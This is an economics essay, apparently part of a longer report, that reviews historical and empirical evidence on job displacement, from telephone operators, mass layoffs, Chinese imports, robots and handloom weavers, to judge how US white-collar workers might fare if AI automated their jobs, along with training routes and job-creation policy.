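*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that essentially all job losses in routine occupations happened during economic downturns, rather than steadily, as generational change would suggest. Routine occupations are jobs that follow set procedures, such as clerical work, sales and machine operation, and they have been shrinking as a share of employment for decades.

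Under the proposed mechanism, firms put off cutting jobs until business turns bad, much as Goldman Sachs expects them to do with AI. When orders return, a firm that has bought accounting software, for example, can manage without the clerks it dismissed. The clerks then have to look for a different kind of work, which takes longer than returning to their old one.

Jaimovich and Siu find that routine occupations account for jobless recoveries, in which output recovers after a recession but employment doesn't. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2016) cites figures showing that US employment grew by a little over 5 percent in the two years after the low point of a recession before 1990, and by just under 1 percent in the recoveries since then.

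Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, support the earlier findings with a different method. They grouped occupations by how employment moved over the business cycle between 1976 and 2013, and the two resulting clusters roughly matched routine and non-routine work. Both clusters' behaviour changed abruptly around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered considerably better from the three recessions that followed.

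Others doubt that technology is the reason. In *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, Foote and Ryan (2014) built a record of employment by occupation going back to 1947 and found that manual middle-skill jobs rose and fell sharply with the economy long before computers, because so many of them are in manufacturing and construction. Clerical and sales jobs have become more sensitive to recessions over time, which fits the automation explanation. But high-skill jobs have too, even though technology was favouring them and, under the theory, firms should have protected them.

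If technology caused jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, because routine work also shrank there. Graetz and Michaels tested this with data on 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly, and industries with more routine work did no worse than before. Only the US figures fit Jaimovich and Siu's account. Graetz and Michaels suggest that American conditions, such as longer unemployment benefits or weaker unions, may be the cause.

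Researchers disagree more about why American firms cut jobs in recessions than about whether they do. The international evidence makes it unlikely that technology produces this pattern everywhere, but a forecast for the United States can use the American pattern without settling its cause. The evidence for that pattern is limited because it comes mostly from three US recessions between 1990 and 2011. Job adverts offer some further support. Hershbein and Kahn's *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change?*, cited by Graetz and Michaels, found that employers raised their skill requirements most in the places that the 2007–09 recession hit hardest, and that the higher requirements persisted.

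Manufacturing after 2000 shows how unevenly jobs can disappear over a decade. Factories lost 5.7 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, about 5.1 million of them in 2000–2003 and 2007–2010, the two recessions and the weak years around them. They lost about 600,000 in the four years between.

The speeds per decade are less reassuring than they look because they are averages. People lose jobs in particular months, often when few other employers are hiring. Foote and Ryan found that unemployed middle-skill workers without a degree rarely moved into higher-skill or lower-skill jobs, and that many who didn't return to middle-skill work stopped looking for work.

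Timing matters even in the slowest case in the second table, the loss of 32 million jobs over forty years. Spread evenly, that is 800,000 jobs a year, roughly the number that retirements would vacate. But if firms kept replacing retirees in good years and made each decade's cuts in a single recession, they would cut 8 million jobs each time, on top of the usual recession losses. The whole US economy lost about 8.7 million payroll jobs in the recession of 2007–09 and its aftermath.

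## What happened to workers whose jobs disappeared?

Most people who lose a job in a shrinking trade eventually find other work, but it often pays less, and the pay gap can last for the rest of their careers. Younger people who would have entered the trade usually do better, because they start in other lines of work. Economists have traced both groups through the automation of telephone exchanges, mass layoffs and Chinese import competition. For industrial robots and the British Industrial Revolution, they have mostly had to rely on averages.

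### Telephone operators

The automation of telephone operators' work is the closest precedent for automating office-type work. In 1920 an operator connected each local call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Dial telephones instead sent electrical pulses to switches at the exchange, which connected the call automatically. Operators made up about 2 percent of working women, and 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women, the group the telephone company AT&T mostly hired from. By 1940 AT&T and its smaller rivals had mechanised exchanges serving more than half of the national network.

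Cities switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to compare 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that didn't. Cities of this size usually switched all at once, and the number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

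The displaced women were hard to follow because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to link about 27,000 operators to their census records from ten years later. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, about a third below the normal rate of staying. The gap is modest because turnover reached 40 percent a year and most of these women would have left anyway. Women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, lost more. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators of all ages who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than those of operators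 in cities that kept the switchboards, and they were 10 points more likely to have moved down to a lower-paying occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a government survey of 78 displaced operators. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many of the 33 had been unemployed for a time and were earning lower wages.

Among the young women who came after them, the share with jobs hardly changed when a city switched (it rose by 0.03 percentage points). But the jobs that disappeared had employed only 0.66 percent of young women, and the estimate's standard error is 0.43 points, so the data can't rule out that many of those jobs went unreplaced. It is clearer where the women who did work ended up. Operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 points, while restaurant work gained 0.8 and secretarial work 0.5. If would-be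 operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, restaurant work would have gained less than 0.1 points and secretarial work less than 0.2. The youngest women mostly went into restaurants, at lower pay, and those in their early twenties into offices, at similar pay.

Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work created for newly available workers. They found no clear fall in wages, but wages could have changed by 10 percent in either direction without showing up in their data.

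The study's findings are encouraging for automation that removes one occupation. White-collar automation would be about thirty times as large relative to employment as the loss of operators' jobs was for working women, and it would remove the secretarial jobs too. The restaurant jobs would remain, but many more people would want them. Timing also helped the young women who came after the operators. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021) dates the invention of mechanical switching to the 1880s, but AT&T did not finish the changeover until 1978. Cities therefore lost their operators in different years, usually while the rest of the local economy was growing. But in cities with the deepest slumps at the start of the Great Depression, switching to dial did reduce young women's employment.

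### Mass layoffs

Census records show the operators' occupations but not their pay. Studies of mass layoffs use payroll or tax records, which show each worker's earnings year by year.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, published in 1993 by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, is the best-known early study. They followed workers in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer and lost their jobs in the 1980s when the firm shrank sharply. In the long run, these workers earned less each year than similar workers who stayed employed, by about 25 percent of their own former earnings. Their pay began to slip about three years before they left. The losses varied little with age or sex, and were large even for people who found new jobs at similar firms.

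*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) extended this to the whole country with Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. The sample was men aged 50 or under who had been in their jobs for at least three years. Their firms had 50 or more employees, cut at least 30 percent of their staff within two years and did not soon rehire. Davis and von Wachter added up each man's losses over the next 20 years, discounted at 5 percent a year.

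| National unemployment when the job was lost | Average loss, in years of former pay | Example: worker on $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 percent | 1.4 | $98,000 |
| Above 8 percent | 2.8 | $196,000 |

Losing a job costs workers more when unemployment is high. Employers hire fewer people in a slump, offer lower pay and ask for more qualifications, according to Equitable Growth (2021), a research and grant-making organisation. Each applicant also faces more competitors.

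An eight-month job search without pay costs two-thirds of a year's earnings. The men in this sample lost two to four times as much, so most of the loss must have come after the first search, through lower wages or more time out of work. A forecast of unemployment therefore leaves out much of what displaced workers lose. Standard models of job search also understate these losses. Of those Davis and von Wachter tested, the model that predicted the largest losses produced less than a quarter of those in the data, and its predictions barely changed in recessions.

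These figures cover only the kind of job loss that does lasting harm, which Davis and von Wachter deliberately chose to study. American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and many of them, perhaps most, lost little. But job losses from white-collar automation would resemble the ones in the study, because the old jobs would not come back and many of the people losing them would have years of experience.

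The economist Huckfeldt found, in US survey data, that the cost of job loss falls almost entirely on workers who then switch occupations. A laid-off accountant who finds another accounting job recovers fairly well, but there would be no such job to find if accounting were fully automated.

Faster displacement means that more people lose their jobs and that each loses more. If all white-collar jobs disappeared evenly over ten years, three-month job searches would bring unemployment to about 5.6 percent, which falls in the table's lower-loss row. Eight-month searches would bring it to about 8.1 percent, and each displaced worker could then expect to lose about twice as much.

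### Chinese imports

The growth of Chinese manufacturing gave economists a larger case to study. In 1991 China supplied 3.1 percent of the manufactured goods that countries exported worldwide, and by 2015 it supplied 17.6 percent. American towns that made furniture, clothing or toys faced competition from cheaper imports, while towns that made other things did not.

Since 2013, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson have measured the effects of the surge in Chinese imports by comparing commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where people both live and work. They calculate each zone's exposure from the industries it had before the surge. Imports might also have risen because American factories were weak, so the researchers use China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the surge caused by changes in China.

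Standard theory predicted that displaced factory workers would move to other industries or regions, spreading the losses across the country. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that this had mostly not happened by 2019, nearly a decade after the surge in Chinese imports levelled off. For every 100 factory jobs that exposed areas lost relative to population, the overall employment rate fell by the equivalent of 86 jobs. Among the native-born, only those aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers. Government payments to the exposed areas rose, but replaced little of the lost income.

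The 2021 study tracked places, whose residents change over time. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) instead followed individuals by linking census and payroll records. The table compares a commuting zone with an otherwise similar one whose exposure was one standard deviation lower. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between a heavily exposed area and an average one. The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

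| Difference from the less exposed area | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults employed (points) | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019 the exposed areas had more than replaced their lost factory jobs, but their population had grown faster than elsewhere, so the share of their adults with jobs was still lower. The new jobs went mainly to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants in their first American job. More than half of the gross job gains were in health care and education, and many of the new jobs were in relatively low-paying industries.

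Among people who worked in factories in 2000, the employment rate in 2010 was about 1 percentage point lower in exposed areas than elsewhere. The gap had mostly closed by 2019, but workers from exposed areas were less likely to have moved up into the best-paid third of jobs, and some who had started in the middle third had dropped into the bottom third. Those who had started in the top third had almost caught up by 2019. Workers from exposed areas were also less likely than factory workers elsewhere to be working in a different area, the opposite of what theory predicted.

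Autor and colleagues attribute the decline in manufacturing jobs mainly to fewer young men without degrees starting factory work, rather than to older men leaving it. The shift out of farming also occurred mostly among young people.

These estimates all measure how much worse exposed areas did than unexposed ones, so they miss any effect that every area shared. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the 2021 study, separates the question of how much of the national fall in manufacturing jobs China explains from the damage to the most exposed communities. This limitation is severe for white-collar automation because there would be no unexposed region to compare with. Displaced workers would also have no unexposed region to move to, although few moved even when there was one.

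The recovery in the exposed areas may also have depended on money from outside. Autor and colleagues suggest, though this is untested, that retiring factory workers brought in Social Security and Medicare payments, which then paid for nurses and carers. A whole country can't receive such transfers from elsewhere. The federal government could tax the owners of AI to pay for care, but that would require a political decision, whereas retired factory workers got their benefits automatically.

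Autor and colleagues argue that job loss is presumably equally scarring whether trade or technology causes it, according to Brookings' summary of their work, *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021). That is probably right for the person who loses the job, but the effects on the economy differ because automation good enough to replace people can also make the remaining firms more productive, which imports do less directly.

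### Industrial robots

Industrial robots provide a more direct test of how automation affects workers. They are programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers. The car industry had 38 percent of all the robots in use.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used nearly the same method as the China studies, predicting each commuting zone's robot use from its original mix of industries and how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe. Compared with a zone without robots, the average increase in robot use lowered the share of local people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and local wages by 0.77 percent. Each additional robot eliminated about six local jobs, including some in shops and building firms that lost customers.

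The national effect is smaller, because cheaper cars benefit buyers everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe this directly, so they estimated it with a model of trade between regions. This lowered their estimate of the losses to 0.2 points of employment, 0.42 percent of wages and 3.3 jobs per robot. With one robot per thousand workers, that is about a third of 1 percent of all jobs over fourteen years.

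Studies of other countries often find no net loss of jobs. Graetz and Michaels compared industries across a group of rich countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced work for low-skilled workers. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany, but growth in service jobs offset the loss. German factory workers mostly stayed with their employer, often in a different role, and the harm fell on young people whom factories would otherwise have hired. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi and colleagues found that cheaper robots increased employment. Several studies have found that firms that automate go on to hire more people, but firm-level studies alone can't show how many jobs competitors lost as a result.

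Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between countries. German and Japanese manufacturers exported much of what their robots made, so higher output could keep workers busy, and German firms have strong works councils and a tradition of retraining. American white-collar employers sell mostly within the US and can dismiss people more easily, so the American estimates are the better guide here. Even these can't be scaled up to AI, because robots took over a narrow set of tasks in a few industries while the rest of the economy grew. Multiplying the result by a hundred would assume that finding a new job gets no harder as more workers are displaced.

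### Handloom weavers and Engels' pause

The studies so far cover automation or trade that affected a small part of the economy. The usual example of machines changing most of an economy is Britain between about 1780 and 1850.

Handloom weavers are the best-known victims of mechanization in Britain. Spinning machines came first, and the cheap yarn they produced made weavers scarce and well paid. Cotton weaving was easy to learn, so people poured into it, and by 1820 Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers. The number of power looms then grew from about 14,000 in 1820 to 100,000 in 1833 and 250,000 in 1850, when only about 40,000 handloom weavers were left. A weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week in the early 1800s but earned about 6 in the early 1830s.

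Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. Much of the fall came before the power loom was common, because so many people had entered the trade. As power looms improved, the weavers who stayed had to accept wages low enough to keep them cheaper than a machine, as the task models predict. Historians disagree about how hard it was to leave the trade. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes the destruction of a way of life. Duncan Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) argues that the trade shrank fairly quickly once nearby factories offered other work. Older weavers and those in remote villages had the fewest alternatives.

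White-collar workers could also see their pay fall without a wave of layoffs. Translators and freelance writers, for instance, can keep finding work if they accept lower rates. Salaried staff are better protected from this because employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep.

The economist Robert Allen called the slow growth of wages in the same period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. Allen estimated in a 2009 paper that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent. Wages eventually caught up, but by then a worker who started in 1790 would have been dead or very old.

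Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New machines raised the demand for capital, profits rose, and owners invested much of those profits. Wages began to rise with productivity only once there was enough capital for the growing workforce. Korinek and Suh model a similar race between automation and capital, but over ten years instead of sixty.

Estimates of how long wages stagnated depend mostly on how historians measure prices, because the prices of bread, rent and clothing moved in different directions. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, which would make the stagnation short. Charles Feinstein recalculated the cost of living in 1998 and found that working-class living standards rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark published a more optimistic series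 in 2005, but Allen disputed his price data. In all of these series, wages had grown little by 1815, and most of the disagreement is about the next thirty years.

War with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, expensive grain, and a population that roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840 would have held down British wages even without machines. America's labour force today is barely growing, and its workers have far more equipment, savings and public support than British workers had then. Allen's case is evidence that rising output does not guarantee rising wages within a working lifetime, but it is weak evidence on whether an AI transition would take sixty years.

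### Why white-collar workers might fare better or worse

The cases differ from full white-collar automation in how many jobs disappeared, where, and what else was available.

| Case | Extent of the losses | Where | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | About 2% of working women | One city at a time | Growing, much of it in offices |
| Mass layoffs | Individual firms | Scattered, many at once in recessions | Depends on unemployment |
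| Chinese imports | Up to one in seven factory workers for each standard deviation of exposure | Manufacturing areas | Growing, but slowly at first in exposed areas |
| Industrial robots | About 0.3% of US jobs | Mostly car-making areas | Growing |
| Handloom weavers | One large trade | Mostly northern England and Scotland | Factories growing, at first not fast enough |
| Full white-collar automation | Up to 62% of US jobs | Everywhere | Hands-on work, which would have to grow to more than two and a half times its size |

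Education is the best reason to think office workers would cope better than factory workers did. Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that import competition did more harm in areas with few college graduates, and the 2025 study found that low-paid factory workers without degrees lost the most. But a degree helped then because employers in growing industries wanted graduates. If software did the work that a degree prepared people for, the degree would be worth much less, although general skills such as dealing with clients might still help in hands-on work.

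Savings also help. A displaced manager with a year's expenses in the bank can hold out for a good job or pay for training as a nurse, while a claims clerk living paycheck to paycheck cannot. That is better for the manager's family, but a longer search raises the unemployment rate. Managers can also lose a larger share of their pay. Someone who goes from $120,000 a year to $50,000 loses 58 percent, far more than the average loss in Pennsylvania, and may have a mortgage based on the old salary. Unemployment benefits replace little of a high salary because states cap the weekly payment.

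In a slow transition, most of the losses would fall on new entrants, who did fairly well after telephone exchanges were automated, but a fast transition would also displace many existing workers. In the ten-year case, even after retirements, about 79 million people would have to move to other work or stop working. If each of them lost 1.4 years of pay, the total would be about 110 million years of earnings, slightly more than the whole white-collar workforce earns in a year. At 2.8 years each, it would be twice that. The actual loss could be lower, because many white-collar workers have been in their jobs for less than three years, or higher, because hardly any of them could return to the same occupation.

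## Would new tasks and growing occupations take in the displaced, and how soon?

If white-collar work disappeared over ten years, about 79 million people who had not yet reached retirement would have to find other work or stop working. Some could take new kinds of jobs, and others could move into existing hands-on jobs. Americans have made both shifts before, but over decades, and the people who lost the old jobs often didn't get the new ones.

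### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The main evidence on new work comes from the Census Bureau's index of roughly 30,000 job titles, which clerks use to match people's descriptions of their jobs to official occupations. Census staff revise the index as new answers turn up. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions from 1940 to 2018 and counted the new titles in each, leaving out rewordings. Mental-health counsellor first appeared in the 1970 index, for example, and wind turbine technician in 2010.

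"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Public census records give each person's occupation but not their exact title, so the estimate depends on the share of titles in each occupation that were new. A new title can also cover part of an older job. For example, a specialist surgeon may do operations that general surgeons used to do.

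The finding is good evidence that the economy keeps creating new kinds of work, but the change took 78 years. Spread evenly, that is just under 8 percent of employment per decade, while full automation in ten years would require 62 percent. Employment also more than tripled over the period, so many of the new titles went to additional workers rather than to displaced ones.

The census does not track individuals over time, so it can't show whether a bookkeeper who lost her job in 1985 became a software trainer, or whether she retired early and a 24-year-old graduate became the trainer. The studies of telephone operators and Chinese imports, which do track individuals, suggest that the second is more likely.

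The kind of new work has also changed. Autor and colleagues find that it appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations between 1940 and 1980, and since then has appeared mostly in highly paid professions, with a smaller share in low-paid services. Full automation would leave people no new work in the professions, so unless the pattern changed again, most of their new work would be low-paid.

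### How fast new tasks have offset automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured new tasks indirectly, from the share of each industry's income that goes to workers. They subtract the changes in that share caused by wages and machine prices, and attribute the rest to changes in which tasks people do. If workers' share of income in the insurance industry fell from 60 to 57 cents of each dollar over five years, with none of the fall due to prices, they would count a 5 percent loss of labour demand through displacement. If the share rose to 63 cents instead, they would count a 5 percent gain through new tasks. Adding up all industries gives the rates below.

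| Period | Labour demand lost to automation, per year | Labour demand added by new tasks, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–87 | 0.48% | 0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | 0.70% | 0.35% |

For forty years, new tasks almost exactly made up for automation, and for the next thirty they made up for half of it.

These rates are inferences. Offshoring and greater market power also lower an industry's labour share, and the method counts both as displacement. It also treats each industry as either losing or gaining tasks in any five-year period, so an industry that automated heavily while creating almost as many new tasks would show up as a small loss. The true rates of displacement and task creation were therefore probably higher.

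Still, losing all white-collar jobs over ten years would mean losing more than 6 percent of today's employment each year, about thirteen times the rate at which new tasks added labour demand after World War II. Over forty years, the annual loss would be more than three times that rate. The comparison is rough because Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labour demand in total pay, not jobs, and because cheaper services would also raise spending on the work that people still do.

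In a 2018 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that automation can encourage new tasks by making labour cheaper relative to capital, which makes it more profitable to invent new uses for people. This may explain the postwar balance, and it would mean that the economy corrects itself in the long run. But the correction did not close the gap in the thirty years after 1987, a period longer than most 45-year-olds who lose a job have left to work.

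### Who would be hiring

Hands-on occupations that already exist could take in displaced workers sooner. The table gives yearly figures from Bureau of Labor Statistics projections for the occupations that would probably hire the most people. It uses the newest projections, for 2025–35, where they are available and slightly older ones elsewhere, including the Bureau's *Employment by major occupational group*.

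| Occupations | Additional jobs per year | Openings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Health care, from aides to doctors | about 190,000 | 1.9 million |
| Construction and extraction | 39,000 | 587,000 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 30,000 | 608,000 |
| Transport and moving goods | 58,000 | 1.9 million |
| **Total** | **about 317,000** | **about 5.0 million** |

In the ten-year case, about 10.3 million people a year would lose white-collar jobs. The additional jobs in these occupations would be enough for 3 percent of those people, and the openings would be enough for almost half.

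The number of openings overstates the room for displaced workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Separations* explains that openings include jobs left by people who stop working or move to another occupation. If a truck driver retires, a roofer takes the driving job, and a newcomer replaces the roofer, the Bureau counts two openings, but there was room for only one newcomer.

Construction gives an idea of how much this matters. The trade association AGC, citing the Bureau's projections for 2024–34, says 7.7 percent of construction workers leave their trade each year. This includes the 3.1 percent of workers who leave the labour force, and most of the rest switch occupations. Counting only the labour force exits and growth of about half a percent a year, a little over two-fifths of construction openings are real room for outsiders. If the proportion is similar in the other groups,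 the 5 million openings a year shrink to about 2.2 million, or roughly a fifth of the people displaced in the ten-year case. Young people would also compete for those openings, as would builders who now leave for office jobs.

The projections of additional jobs understate how many people the growing occupations could take. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment, so its projections of total employment follow the size of the labour force. It expects only 5.9 million more jobs by 2035, partly because it expects few additional workers. The economy added 16.7 million jobs over the previous decade, when more workers were available. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports have linked slower job growth to the sharp fall in immigration.

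At that pace, about 1.7 million jobs a year, the economy could replace the 32 million jobs in the narrow count in about twenty years, if the new jobs were in work AI couldn't do and the labour force was barely growing. Replacing the jobs in the wide count at the same pace would take about sixty years.

Hands-on occupations would also have to grow much faster than any large occupational group is growing now. To employ everyone who has a white-collar job today, they would need to grow by about 10 percent a year for ten years, 5 percent a year for twenty, or 2.5 percent a year for forty. The Bureau projects that health care support, the fastest-growing group, will grow by 13.3 percent over the decade to 2035, or about 1.3 percent a year.

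AI creates some physical work, mostly by using electricity. The Bureau expects the US to add 58,800 jobs in utilities, 120,400 in data processing and computing infrastructure, and 75,900 for electricians by 2035. These counts partly overlap, and some of the data centre jobs are desk jobs. Even without adjusting for this, the total is about 255,000 jobs over ten years, less than a third of the number displaced in a single month of the ten-year case.

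Care work is the most likely to grow much faster. The Bureau expects 847,300 more home health and personal care aides by 2035, more than a seventh of all additional jobs. The federal health agency HRSA projects that demand will rise by 38 percent for personal care aides and 36 percent for home health aides, while the Bureau's 2024–34 projection showed employment in the two jobs rising by 17 percent. HRSA suggests that supply may be growing more slowly than demand. So some people probably aren't getting care they need, and displaced workers could provide it if somebody paid them. But the median aide earned $35,800 in 2025. A former accountant might refuse that wage for a long time, and many families can't afford to pay more.

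### How long the training takes

Some of these jobs take years to learn, while others take days.

| Occupation | Usual way in | Median pay, 2025 | Openings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health or personal care aide | High school diploma or less, sometimes a short course and a test | $35,800 | 766,000 |
| Construction labourer or helper | Learns on the job | $46,680 | 137,000 |
| Electrician | Apprenticeship of 4 or 5 years; licence in most states | $63,190 | 72,700 |
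| Registered nurse | Usually a degree of about 4 years; exam and state licence | $97,550 | 180,800 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* describes an apprenticeship as about 2,000 hours of paid work a year plus classes. An apprentice therefore has a job from the first day, at lower pay than a qualified electrician, and counts as employed in the official statistics. The hard part for a former office worker is finding a contractor who will take on a beginner, because qualified electricians have to supervise the training. If 1 in 100 of the people displaced in the ten-year case became electricians, they would outnumber the openings in the trade.

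Nursing students, by contrast, are mostly outside the labour force unless they also work or look for work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*, the shortest ordinary route is a hospital diploma, which takes two to three years, but there are accelerated programmes for people who already have a degree in another subject. Those programmes usually take 12 to 18 months once a student has the required science courses, so a displaced analyst with a biology degree could be a nurse in less than two years. But WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook*, which republishes the Bureau's newest figures, gives only 180,800 openings a year, enough for fewer than 2 in 100 of the people displaced.

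If a tenth of the displaced enrolled in 18-month courses, about 1.5 million people would be in class at any time. The unemployment rate would be about 0.9 percentage points lower than if they were all searching for work, but they would have to live on savings, loans or a partner's pay. After the first 18 months, about a million would graduate each year and apply for nursing jobs.

Jobs as aides and labourers need little training and together have about 900,000 openings a year. They are the fastest route into work for someone without savings, but they pay the least. The Bureau lists back injuries among the risks of nursing, and many office workers in their fifties couldn't lift patients or carry drywall for a full shift. Training time matters most for the better-paid hands-on jobs, while low pay and physical strain would keep people out of the rest.

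### Would people do the new tasks?

So far the comparison has used jobs that exist now. Economists disagree about who would do the jobs that AI itself makes possible.

In a 2024 essay, David Autor argued that AI could let more people do work that now requires elite training. His example was the nurse practitioner, a nurse with further training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. The Bureau expects the number of nurse practitioners to grow by 41 percent by 2035, faster than any other occupation. Software that gave guidance and caught mistakes could extend this pattern to legal advice, teaching or engineering. Autor presented this as a possibility, not a forecast.

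Full automation removes most of this gain in office work. If the software can make the diagnosis on its own, nobody needs a less trained person to make it with help. The idea holds up better in hands-on jobs, where it could shorten the delays in the training table. With software guiding them through changing a dressing or checking medication, care aides might learn part of a nurse's job in months. States would have to change their licensing rules, and professional associations that benefit from them would probably resist.

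Daron Acemoglu puts more weight on what companies choose to invent. A developer can build a tool that helps electricians find faults or one that replaces call centre workers, and tax law affects which is more profitable. With Andrea Manera and Restrepo, he estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. At those rates, a firm might replace a worker with software that is no cheaper before tax.

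Evidence from patents supports part of his argument. Autor and colleagues classed a patent as augmenting an occupation if its wording resembled descriptions of what the occupation produces, and as automating it if the wording resembled descriptions of the tasks its workers do. Occupations with more augmenting patents gained more new job titles and more demand for their workers, while automating patents slowed the appearance of new titles and reduced demand. The harm from automating patents has grown since about 1980, but the benefit from augmenting patents has not. The kind of technology people invent therefore seems to affect how much new work appears, and tax changes could influence what they invent.

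Today's AI would be hard to steer in the same way, because the same model can both assist workers and replace them. A model that helps an adjuster draft a letter this year may draft it unaided next year, after an upgrade the insurer didn't ask for. Acemoglu's proposals could delay full automation or prevent it in some occupations. Once machines did all white-collar tasks more cheaply than people, changing tax rates would matter only if the change were large enough to make people cheaper again.

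Anton Korinek doubts that new tasks would protect workers at all. In the past, people did the new tasks because machines could not learn them. A spinning machine, for example, could not learn a railway clerk's job. AI that could learn any cognitive task would also learn the new ones, and might do so faster than people, because a developer can train a model once and run thousands of copies, while each worker has to learn separately. Prompt engineering is a small example. In 2023 companies advertised high salaries for people skilled at writing instructions for AI models. By 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described the job as obsolete, partly because the models had become better at understanding ordinary requests.

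One short-lived job proves little, but it illustrates a weakness in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. Much of the new work the Bureau expects AI to create is white-collar, so full automation would remove it along with the old jobs. The Bureau expects professional, scientific and technical services to add 926,700 jobs by 2035, largely because of demand for AI, and expects the number of data scientists to grow by 34.6 percent. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

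Korinek's argument is strongest if full automation happens, because the only new tasks left for people would then be those that need a body or that customers want a person to do. Even then, as in Restrepo's model, firms would still use people for something as long as computing capacity is limited, though possibly for much lower pay.

Other economists expect lasting demand for work that customers want a person to do. In 2022, Korinek himself, with Megan Juelfs, called jobs that people could hand to machines but would rather not "nostalgic jobs." Diners still pay for waiters although they could collect their own food, and concert tickets cost far more than recordings. If AI made other things cheap, people with money might spend a larger share of it on human attention.

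This argument also bears on how many workers would be displaced. Many white-collar jobs already depend partly on a human being present. Teaching, health professions, counselling and social work had about 23 million jobs in 2024, roughly a quarter of all white-collar employment. If parents, patients and voters insisted on people for that work, the jobs could survive even if AI did every task in them better and more cheaply. The number of workers to reabsorb would then be closer to 78 million than 102 million.

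But the preference for human service can change when machines are much cheaper. Many customers said they preferred bank tellers and travel agents to machines, then used the machines. Schools and hospitals also depend mostly on public money and insurance, so their budgets could determine whether they keep human staff before parents or patients have a say. Demand for human service also depends on customers' incomes, so lawyers who lost their jobs would hire fewer personal trainers.

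### Paying for jobs directly

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, argues in *On AI* that full employment should be the goal of policy if AI causes large job losses, and that the government should create jobs if employers don't (Sperling, 2026). He agrees that the government should share the gains from AI widely, but he objects to a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, and to newer versions that would pay out dividends or shares in AI companies. He thinks supporters of equal payments underrate the purpose and social contact that people get from work, and that the payments would use up the money needed to create jobs. He also thinks workers need a tight job market to bargain for better pay. Irwin and Brown summarise his plan as using revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

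Sperling's precedent is the New Deal, when unemployment reached 24.9 percent. Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques would cost much less than running work programmes, which required housing, transport and supervision. Roosevelt chose work programmes anyway to protect people's self-respect. Sperling cites research finding that participants in one of them, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. Most were young men starting their careers, so the benefit might be smaller for a 50-year-old manager.

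The New Deal also shows that a government can hire quickly. The Works Progress Administration began in 1935 and within a year employed more than 3 million people, about 6 percent of the labour force. The same share today would be about 10 million people, roughly one year's displacement in the ten-year case. At the current median wage of about $51,000, their pay alone would cost $510 billion a year. Hiring all 79 million people who would need other work over the ten years would cost about $4 trillion a year, more than half of current federal spending.

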